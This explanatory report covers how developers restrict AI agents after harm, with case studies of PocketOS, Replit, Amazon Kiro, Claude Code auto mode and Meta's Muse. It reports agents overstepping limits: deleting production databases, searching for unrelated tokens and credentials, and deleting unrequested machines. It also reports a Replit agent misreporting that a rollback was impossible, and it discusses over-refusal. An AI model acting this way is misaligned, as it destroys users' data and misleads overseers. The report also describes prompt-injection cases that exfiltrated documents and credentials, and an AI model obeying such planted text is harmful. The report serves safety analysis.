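# Restricting AI agents after they cause harm: the trade-off between capability, safety and usefulness

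## What developers can restrict after an agent causes harm

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or another company's interface, over many steps. It can run a command that a chatbot would only suggest. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by the cyber security agencies of five countries, adds that agents make their own long-term plans toward goals whose details the user has left open, and work without continuous human intervention. People want agents for this independence, but it also means an agent can do a good deal of damage before anyone checks on it.

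In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After an incident like these, the developer can weaken the model, block some requests, limit what the agent can access, or keep the model from the public. Each of these restrictions prevents some useful work, and each assumes something about what caused the harm. A developer who misdiagnoses the cause may lose that useful work without fixing the problem.

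### Mistakes, unauthorized actions and misuse

An honest mistake is a permitted step that goes wrong. In July 2026 some users of GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, lost their files. According to an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model had tried to create a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the setting that tells programs where to find a user's personal folder, and had deleted the personal folder instead. This happened most often when users had switched on full access and ran the agent without a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can affect. The loss of the folder is a harmful side effect, which is damage that an agent does while pursuing a task but that the task did not call for.

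An unauthorized action differs from a slip because the agent takes a step nobody allowed in order to get the job done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a case from inside the company. A user had asked the model to keep a data pipeline running, and one job could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied what it found to another machine and relaunched the job. None of these steps was a slip, but the user had not authorized the model to find credentials and move them.

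Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses the model to cause. The Australian-led guidance gives the hypothetical example of a company insider who tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both actions, so it does both and erases the insider's traces.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinctions for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In misuse, the user intends harm; in misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; and in a mistake, the system does not know its output will do harm. They use "know" broadly enough to cover a bias instilled by training, and they warn that real cases mix the categories. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* defines misuse more broadly, to include careless instructions. Limiting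 misuse to intentional harm is more useful for choosing a remedy, because vetting users for bad intentions does little to prevent carelessness.

Another case from OpenAI's system card shows how much the categories blur. A user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files, some of which may have held unsaved work. Developers could read this as a mix-up of names and add a better check before deletion, or read it as a decision to go ahead without permission and train the model to stop and ask. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts such harms by root cause rather than by surface behavior. That is the right principle, but after a real incident the parties often dispute the root cause.

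### Where a restriction can go

| Place | Plain example | Source of harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability removed from the model | The model can no longer write working attack code | Misuse, and unauthorized actions that need the skill |
| Propensities changed by training | The model learns to ask before it deletes anything | Mistakes and unauthorized actions; misuse, if the model also learns to refuse |
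| Safeguard classifier | A second model blocks a request for malware | Misuse; mistakes and unauthorized actions, if it checks the agent's commands too |
| Permissions and sandboxes | The agent can change one project folder and nothing else on the disk | Mistakes and unauthorized actions; misuse only where the user cannot lift the limit |
| The customer's own infrastructure | Backups sit behind a password that the agent never receives | All three, by making the damage smaller |
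| Verified access | Only vetted security professionals get the less restricted version | Misuse |
| Withholding release | The developer keeps the model in-house | All three among outside users, none inside the company |

The top two rows depend on a distinction between capability, what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, how often it does something it is able to do. *ScopeBench* (2026) measures the two separately, using 30 security tasks in which an agent can reach the objective only by going outside a set scope. One version of the instructions leaves the scope out to test whether the agent has the skill, and the other states the scope to test whether the agent breaks it anyway.

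Developers can try to remove a capability from the model. Anthropic experimented with this while training Claude Opus 4.7, trying to reduce the model's cyber skills more than its other skills, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Shah and colleagues write that researchers have not yet achieved complete removal, and that it may impair too many beneficial uses to be practical. One reason is that a skill with harmful uses shares internal representations with related harmless skills. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how standard methods for suppressing the harmful skill degrade the harmless ones. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favors this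 approach, arguing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. It also notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise good documents, so discarding whole documents loses good data.

Making an agent less capable is the wrong response to an honest mistake, such as confusing two folders. Shah and colleagues list improving a system's capabilities among their remedies for mistakes, along with staged deployment, avoiding situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect.

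Training a propensity leaves the skill in place and changes how often the model uses it. OpenAI had relied on extra cautious prompts to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.5 on avoidance alone and level with it on a metric that also requires the model to finish the task. These results did not carry over to a related propensity. OpenAI also reports that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

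An agent's propensities can also depend on the wording of a prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent "overeager" when it exceeds its authorized scope on a harmless task that it could have finished within that scope. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the rate of overeager behavior in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers deleted the sentence stating the authorized scope. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to that sentence rather than inferring the limits from the task. If so, a good score with the sentence present is weak evidence of how the agent will behave for users who don't state a scope.

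Training can also address misuse by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, but this leads to over-refusal, in which the model refuses requests it should have carried out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They discuss future, generally intelligent systems, but the concern extends to current agents because an agent that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a user who wants to cause harm.

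A safeguard classifier is a separate model that inspects requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A false positive is a harmless request or action that a safeguard blocks. A fallback model is an older or weaker model that answers when a classifier blocks the stronger one. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It concedes that they can hinder harmless users, and it lets those users retry on a less capable model.

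Classifiers can check an agent's actions as well as a person's requests. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code to approve or stop commands, and reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions. Such a classifier has little basis for stopping a harmful action when the instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which covers the harm that helpful agents do without any attacker, points out that several published defenses assume an attacker, so their value in ordinary failures is unclear.

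Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can read or change through its credentials, tools and network access. They work even if developers don't know why the agent caused harm. For example, Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the cause would have been a user, an attacker or the model itself. An essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that limits outside the model do not help against malicious users. These positions are compatible because a limit's effectiveness depends on who controls it. An employer's sandbox can hold against a dishonest employee, but someone who runs the agent on his own machine can switch the sandbox off.

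A limit on what an agent can reach also fails if an attacker can use a destination it permits. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect to Anthropic's servers because it needs them to function. Although the sandbox worked as designed, hidden instructions in a file got Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers.

The customer's infrastructure is mostly outside the developer's control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to give each agent the fewest privileges its task needs, to keep agents away from logs they could alter, and to make actions reversible. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which means the customer withholds other work from them. Most of these measures don't make errors less likely. A backup, for example, only reduces the damage an error does.

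Verified access gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes one such scheme, which has had three tiers for security professionals since October 2026. Verified access helps prevent misuse but does little else. Vetting establishes who is asking and perhaps why, but a vetted user's agent can still make harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

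The remaining option is to withhold the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage if released. Withholding a model keeps it from harming outside users, but they also can't use it for their work. The model can still cause harm when the company uses it internally. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to a research model that it had never released.

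### Harm avoided and work lost

Developers can compare these options by the expected harm and the share of legitimate work that the agent still does after the restriction. The expected harm over a period is the number of tasks, times the errors per task, times the damage per error.

Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely in its own deployments, while the possible damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* gives the example of an agent asked for ways to save money. If the agent misunderstands the request, the worst it can do with read-only access to the user's accounts is give bad advice, but with permission to make transfers it could also move money.

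Lost work is easy to underestimate because the chance of a block grows with each command in a task. If 0.4% of harmless commands are blocked, which is Anthropic's figure, and blocks are independent, about 8% of harmless 20-command tasks will have at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.077). How many of those tasks fail depends on whether the agent has another permitted route or the user steps in.

Harm and completed permitted work must be measured on the same tasks to be compared meaningfully, because an agent that refuses everything does no harm. OpenAI's combined metric for GPT-5.6 measures both on the same tasks. On *ScopeBench* tasks, the correct behavior is to leave the objective unmet, so the benchmark can be used to test whether an agent respects a boundary, but not to measure how much permitted work the agent gives up in doing so.

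### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, an agent does 10,000 tasks worth $5 each and makes two destructive errors, each costing $20,000. The developer could replace it with a weaker model that completes 10% fewer tasks and makes half as many errors. Or the customer could keep the agent and spend $3,000 on narrow credentials and separate backups, which would cut the damage to $1,000 per error.

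| Option | Work done | Cost of barriers | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50,000 | $0 | 2 × $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Weaker model | $45,000 | $0 | 1 × $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Credentials and backups | $50,000 | $3,000 | 2 × $1,000 | $45,000 |

The weaker model is much better than doing nothing, and the barriers are much better than the weaker model, even though the agent behind them errs as often as it ever did. But the bottom row assumes that the barriers always hold. Let *f* be the share of errors in which they fail, so that the full $20,000 is lost. The average error then costs $1,000 + $19,000*f*, and the net value of the barriers becomes

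$50,000 − $3,000 − 2 × ($1,000 + $19,000*f*) = $45,000 − $38,000*f*.

This equals the weaker model's $25,000 when *f* = 20/38, or about 53%. If the barriers fail in a larger share of errors, the weaker model is the better choice. The choice between the two remedies depends mostly on *f*, because the threshold changes little with the number of errors the agent makes. It is 58% with one error, 53% with two and 50% with four.

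A customer can also use both remedies. The weaker model behind the same barriers nets $41,000 − $19,000*f*, where *f* is the share of errors in which the barriers fail. This is more than the barriers alone net if *f* is above about 21%. At 53%, each remedy alone is worth $25,000 and the two together are worth $31,000.

A failure rate of 53% is probably far too high for a backup against honest mistakes, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident is not looking for the password to the backups. But *f* is the share of errors that the backup fails to stop, and when the error is an unauthorized action, getting past a barrier may be part of the error. GPT-5.6, for example, looked for cached credentials because a job lacked access. Anthropic says that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody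 had thought to write down. A more capable agent may therefore cause fewer errors while a larger share of them gets past the backup, so a value of *f* that a customer measured with last year's model may be far too low for this year's.

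## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday, April 24, 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*), a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data. All four companies had some part in the loss, and they have not agreed on who was at fault.

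### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted a little over 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, where a login detail wasn't what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that can hold a database.

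To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway instructions on the account holder's behalf. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent put the token into a one-line command that called volumeDelete, and Railway's servers ran it without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, the live records that customers depend on. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the command deleted them too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for a person to step in.

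### What PocketOS lost and what it got back

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still in the billing system but no longer in the database.

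Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 30 hours, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion, not a measurement of the outage. When he wrote the post, his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data.

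On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Articles that give three months of lost bookings as the final damage are out of date. The incident still caused a weekend of disruption and manual work, plus whatever work was needed to merge the recovered records with those the rental companies had made in the meantime.

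PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site copies in case a data center fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, but does not say which copy the restored data came from. Crane did not know that any usable copy existed, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

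### Faults in the agent and faults in the infrastructure

The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential that PocketOS had made for another purpose. This was an unauthorized action in the terms of the previous section, and also a mistake if the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging. Either way, it could have looked up the volume or asked Crane first. His project configuration contained explicit safety rules, and one of them, written in capital letters with an expletive, apparently forbade guessing.

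The token could do far more than its job required. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything, with no way for customers to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens for a whole account, for a workspace, and for a single project or one environment within it, plus a separate scheme for third-party apps acting on a user's behalf. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

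Abdelwahab seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have prevented the deletion. The first three kinds he lists differ in where they work, and he doesn't mention a version of them that can edit domains but not delete storage. The domains were probably those of the live service, so PocketOS would have needed a token that worked in production. A Railway token limited to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Limiting which operations the token could perform would have stopped the agent, and Crane says customers had requested such limits for years.

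Railway also gave people 48 hours to change their mind after deleting a volume through its website, but applied no delay when a program called volumeDelete. Abdelwahab had described the delay as the default on the company's blog before the incident.

The backups failed for a simpler reason. They were stored in the volume the agent deleted, so they did not provide a second barrier against deletion. Crane quotes the sentence in Railway's documentation that warns of this, but he had evidently not acted on it.

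### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this answer as an on-the-record admission. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, advised readers to be skeptical of some details because they came from the chatbot.

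The Verge's caution is justified. A language model generates an answer from the text in its context, which here included the rules, the commands and an upset user's question. That answer may not describe the process that led to the deletion. A different model that had never touched the database could write much the same confession after reading the same session. The question also presupposed that something had gone badly wrong, and a model trained to be agreeable will tend to accept that and apologize.

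The agent also overstated the case against itself in its confession. The only rule it quoted in full forbids destructive *git* commands, which overwrite a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The agent extended the rule to the deletion, which is ethically reasonable but does not show that it broke the rule.

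The right fix depends on why the agent deleted the volume. If it believed the volume belonged to staging, Railway could help by showing it the environment's name and requiring it to repeat that name before a deletion. If the agent never considered which environment it was in, showing the name might not have helped. If it knew the volume wasn't staging and deleted it anyway, the problem would be in Anthropic's training. The confession suggests a mistaken belief, but it is only the agent's own account, written afterwards.

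The session log is better evidence because it records, in order, which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. Crane later went through the log in public with an interviewer from the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* describes the log as showing an agent that found the keys by itself, entered production and deleted the database. Such a log can establish whether the agent looked up the volume first, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent did not.

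### Who blamed whom, and what changed

Crane attributed the event to failures by Cursor and Railway and to poor backup design. He judged Railway's part arguably worse than Cursor's because Railway's design exposed every customer with production data. He criticized Cursor because it had advertised guardrails that it said could stop commands that might destroy a production environment, and because users had previously complained that their agents ignored instructions. He did not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, which would help in judging his criticism of Cursor. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

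Crane said little about his own part, except that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that he drew criticism on social media, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, and the agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use. But letting an agent read a disk also gives it every password stored there, and PocketOS had left one on the disk. Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI", Good Morning America reported.

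Railway changed its product within days. It announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on the website already did. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began to delay deleting backups, and it promised to make the reach of each token clearer. He did not announce tokens limited to specific operations or the confirmation step that Crane had demanded.

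Railway had a good reason to delay deletions rather than require confirmation, because its customers' automated scripts delete volumes too. A confirmation that an agent can't complete would also stop those scripts, since no one is at the keyboard to type the volume's name. With a delay they run as before, and the main drawback is presumably two more days of storage for each deleted volume, which is about as small a drawback as a restriction on agents can have.

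The fix is narrower than Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" might suggest. An agent with a database password can still empty the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume. The 48-hour delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes, but a delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

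Railway's chief executive replied to Crane's first message that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had "evals for this", meaning tests of how agents behave. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own assistant. Cursor's agent called the API directly, without involving that assistant, so those tests would not have caught the problem.

When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it found no statement from Cursor, which made the agent, or Anthropic, which made the model, about their part in the incident. The public record therefore includes a detailed defense from the cloud provider but none from the other two companies.

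### Was it only a matter of permissions?

Many engineers hold that accidental deletions like this one are not the model's fault. They argue that the agent could delete the database because someone gave it a credential that allowed this, or left one where it could find it, and that the remedy is to take the credential away. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that such events "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." This may be right, but it also suits his employer, Prisma, which sells database tools.

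The best evidence for it is an incident eleven days earlier. On April 13 a Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that two volumes were in conflict and that they had used the same volumeDelete call to delete the one with the production data. The customer describes the choice as their own and does not mention an AI tool, though the post does not rule one out. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

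A person with a powerful enough token can make this error, and apparently one did. Railway knew that a customer had lost a production database because of the gap in its API, but closed the gap only after an agent deleted another customer's database and that customer's post about it spread widely. Railway's changelog contrasts agents with humans, who it says hesitate before a bad command, but its own support forum contained a counterexample. The April 13 reply is also hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps off-site copies for everyone, since Railway might have been able to use such copies to restore that customer's data too.

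However, the two cases began differently. The forum customer meant to delete a volume, had the authority to do so and chose the wrong one. The PocketOS agent had a login problem in a test environment, searched unrelated files for someone else's token and used it to delete storage. A human developer would probably have asked a colleague for the right credential. The agent's behavior would be odd in an employee, and a manager would want to discuss it even if the token should never have been there. The permissions explain why the call succeeded and did so much damage, but not why the agent made it.

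A model with a stronger habit of checking would probably have avoided this deletion. The agent could have reported the mismatch and waited, looked up which environment the volume served, or read the API documentation for volumeDelete. As the Railway employee pointed out on April 13, that documentation warns that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. None of these steps takes unusual ability. The survey finding from the previous section, that Claude Code overstepped far more often once researchers removed a sentence about its scope, suggests that such habits vary with things developers control.

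A better habit makes such errors less frequent but does not eliminate them. In the Hacker News discussion that jeremyccrane opened with *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, the commenter maxbond argued that a model can produce any sequence of text, including one that destroys a database, and that any failure without a strong engineering control against it will happen eventually. "Eventually" could be a very long time, so the rate still matters. Suppose one agent deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks and a more careful one does so once in a million. If customers run a million tasks a month, the more careful agent reduces the losses from ten databases a month to one, on average, but that one loss is still severe for the customer affected.

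The options differ in how surely they would have worked on April 24 and in what they would have cost in normal use:

| Change | Likely effect on April 24 | Cost in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only edit domains | The deletion fails | Almost none |
| Token limited to the staging environment | The deletion fails | PocketOS needs another token for live domains |
| Token limited to the production environment | The deletion probably succeeds | PocketOS manages more tokens |
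| 48-hour delay on API deletions | The service goes down, and PocketOS restores the volume | Two more days of storage |
| Backups with another provider | The service goes down, and PocketOS restores recent data | Storage fees and upkeep |
| Confirmation by a person outside the session | The agent has to wait | Automated deletions also have to wait |
| A model that checks before it deletes | It probably stops | More questions and slower work |
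| A less capable model | Unclear | Worse results on every task |

The bottom row is unclear because a weaker model might have failed to find the token or write the command, but it might also have made a different mistake sooner. Crane stressed that he had paid for the most capable model because vendors would otherwise have told him to buy a better one. To delete the database, the agent had to read files and call a cloud provider's interface, and a coding agent that couldn't do these things would not be much use to a company like PocketOS.

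The argument from permissions is therefore right about the best remedy. A narrow token or a delay would have prevented most of the harm for very little lost work, whatever the agent's reasons were. But the argument is incomplete as an account of the cause, because it treats an agent's search for unused credentials as unchangeable. Anthropic and Cursor could train and instruct agents not to do this, and customers with badly scoped tokens, who are probably numerous, would benefit without changing anything.

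### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing during a freeze. The agent then told him the database could not be rolled back, but he tried and it worked, which is another reason to check an agent's account of its own accident. Replit had built the agent and also hosted its users' software, so it had no other vendor to blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Like Railway's changes, these mostly limited the damage an agent's error could do.

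Amazon was firmer in rejecting blame for its coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources at the company, that AI tools had triggered at least two outages. According to TechTarget, one source said Kiro had concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon confirmed one disruption, in December 2025, to a single service that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and called the report of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson gave the same explanation to the trade publication CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

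The outage and Amazon's explanation are confirmed, but the claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon's statement does not specify who or what ran the damaging command. The company argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Both points can be true, as they were at PocketOS.

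After the disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, argued persuasively that the original problem was giving Kiro a human operator's permissions in a system whose safety had depended on a colleague asking whether the operator was sure. Peer review restores that check. It would help against a careless engineer as much as against an agent, so we can't tell from the remedy which of them Amazon thought was responsible.

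All of these companies have an interest in who is blamed. Railway was promoting a service that connects agents to its platform when the PocketOS agent deleted the database, and Abdelwahab's post recommends that service as the safer option. Crane had customers to answer to and had contacted lawyers. Amazon sells both Kiro and the access controls that someone misconfigured, and a finding of user error puts the blame on neither product. The companies' claims deserve more trust when they go against these interests, as when Railway admitted that its API lacked a protection its website had.

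## Claude Code and Meta's Muse: limits set by permissions

The token that PocketOS's agent found could do almost anything on Railway. A company that sells an agent can build narrower limits into the product without making the model less capable. Anthropic has done this with Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own machine. Meta's Muse, a consumer agent launched in September 2026, also depends on permissions, but some users were surprised to learn what they had permitted.

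### Why Anthropic caps the damage

Anthropic has quickly widened Claude's access, which is partly why it is concerned that rarer failures can now do more damage. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude that much access, and its developers were more productive as a result.

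When failures become rarer but more damaging, expected harm can rise or fall. If failures become ten times rarer and each does a hundred times more damage, expected harm rises tenfold. Anthropic publishes no figures showing whether expected harm from its own deployments is rising or falling, but its advice to developers doesn't depend on them. Because training and classifiers can't rule out every failure, the company advises developers to set a hard boundary on what the agent can reach before they work on steering the model's behavior.

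Limits can also make an agent more useful, because people can let it work unsupervised within them. For example, Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more broadly than one that writes to the live system.

### Approval prompts

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks, however, users were reading each prompt less carefully as they saw more of them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. They approved about 93% of the prompts.

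Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, but it also gives better evidence of how carefully users decide. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they were willing to say no when asked about a whole plan.

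Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been more careless than developers at work because none of their own code was at stake, but that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain the decline.

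Many users had already found the permission prompts too disruptive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off, which left those users with less protection than a milder restriction might have given them. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic thinks they had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. It warns that watching for trouble takes skill and attention, and will get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

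### Sandboxes

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Most actions within these limits need no approval, so the number of approval prompts fell by 84%.

The main drawback of the sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine has to happen outside the sandbox. The agent can still damage the project folder.

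Users of Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, can't be expected to judge commands, so Anthropic gave it a stricter boundary that doesn't rely on their judgment. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and the code can reach only the folders the user has shared. A user can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. An agent confined this way could not have picked up a token like PocketOS's unless the token was in a shared folder.

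This stricter boundary caused two problems. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside and kept code execution inside. Corporate security teams also objected that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

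### Automatic checks of actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. It checks actions such as shell commands and web requests before they run, but not file reads or project edits, which are unlikely to do lasting damage. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

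The rules cover the behavior that began the PocketOS incident. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and started searching the user's files for other access tokens, which auto mode is designed to block.

The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about what the first has flagged. Anthropic also published error rates for the fast filter alone, which show what the second stage changes:

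| Error | Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager action missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempt to send out private data missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic chose to miss more dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions. With the fast filter alone, about 83% of harmless 20-command tasks would be blocked at least once, instead of 8%, again assuming that blocks are independent. Users who had switched off the approval prompts would probably have switched off a filter that interrupted them this often. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

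In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Vague requests should therefore be the hardest cases, and an outside stress test suggests that a user's protection depends heavily on how clearly they write. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of the test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The testers varied how vague and how risky the requests were, so the 81% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

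Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, or 89%, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total only to 943, and users would have had to answer all those prompts. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, and the study provides less evidence on the harder question of what a user has consented to.

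Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's claim that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

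On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who actually reads every command.

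### What Muse's users had permitted

Muse handles everyday tasks such as shopping, appointments and messages. By November 2026 it had more than 10 million downloads. That month Reuters described over two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about things Muse had done without being asked. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, the version of the investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes an employee who received a reminder on her own phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications.

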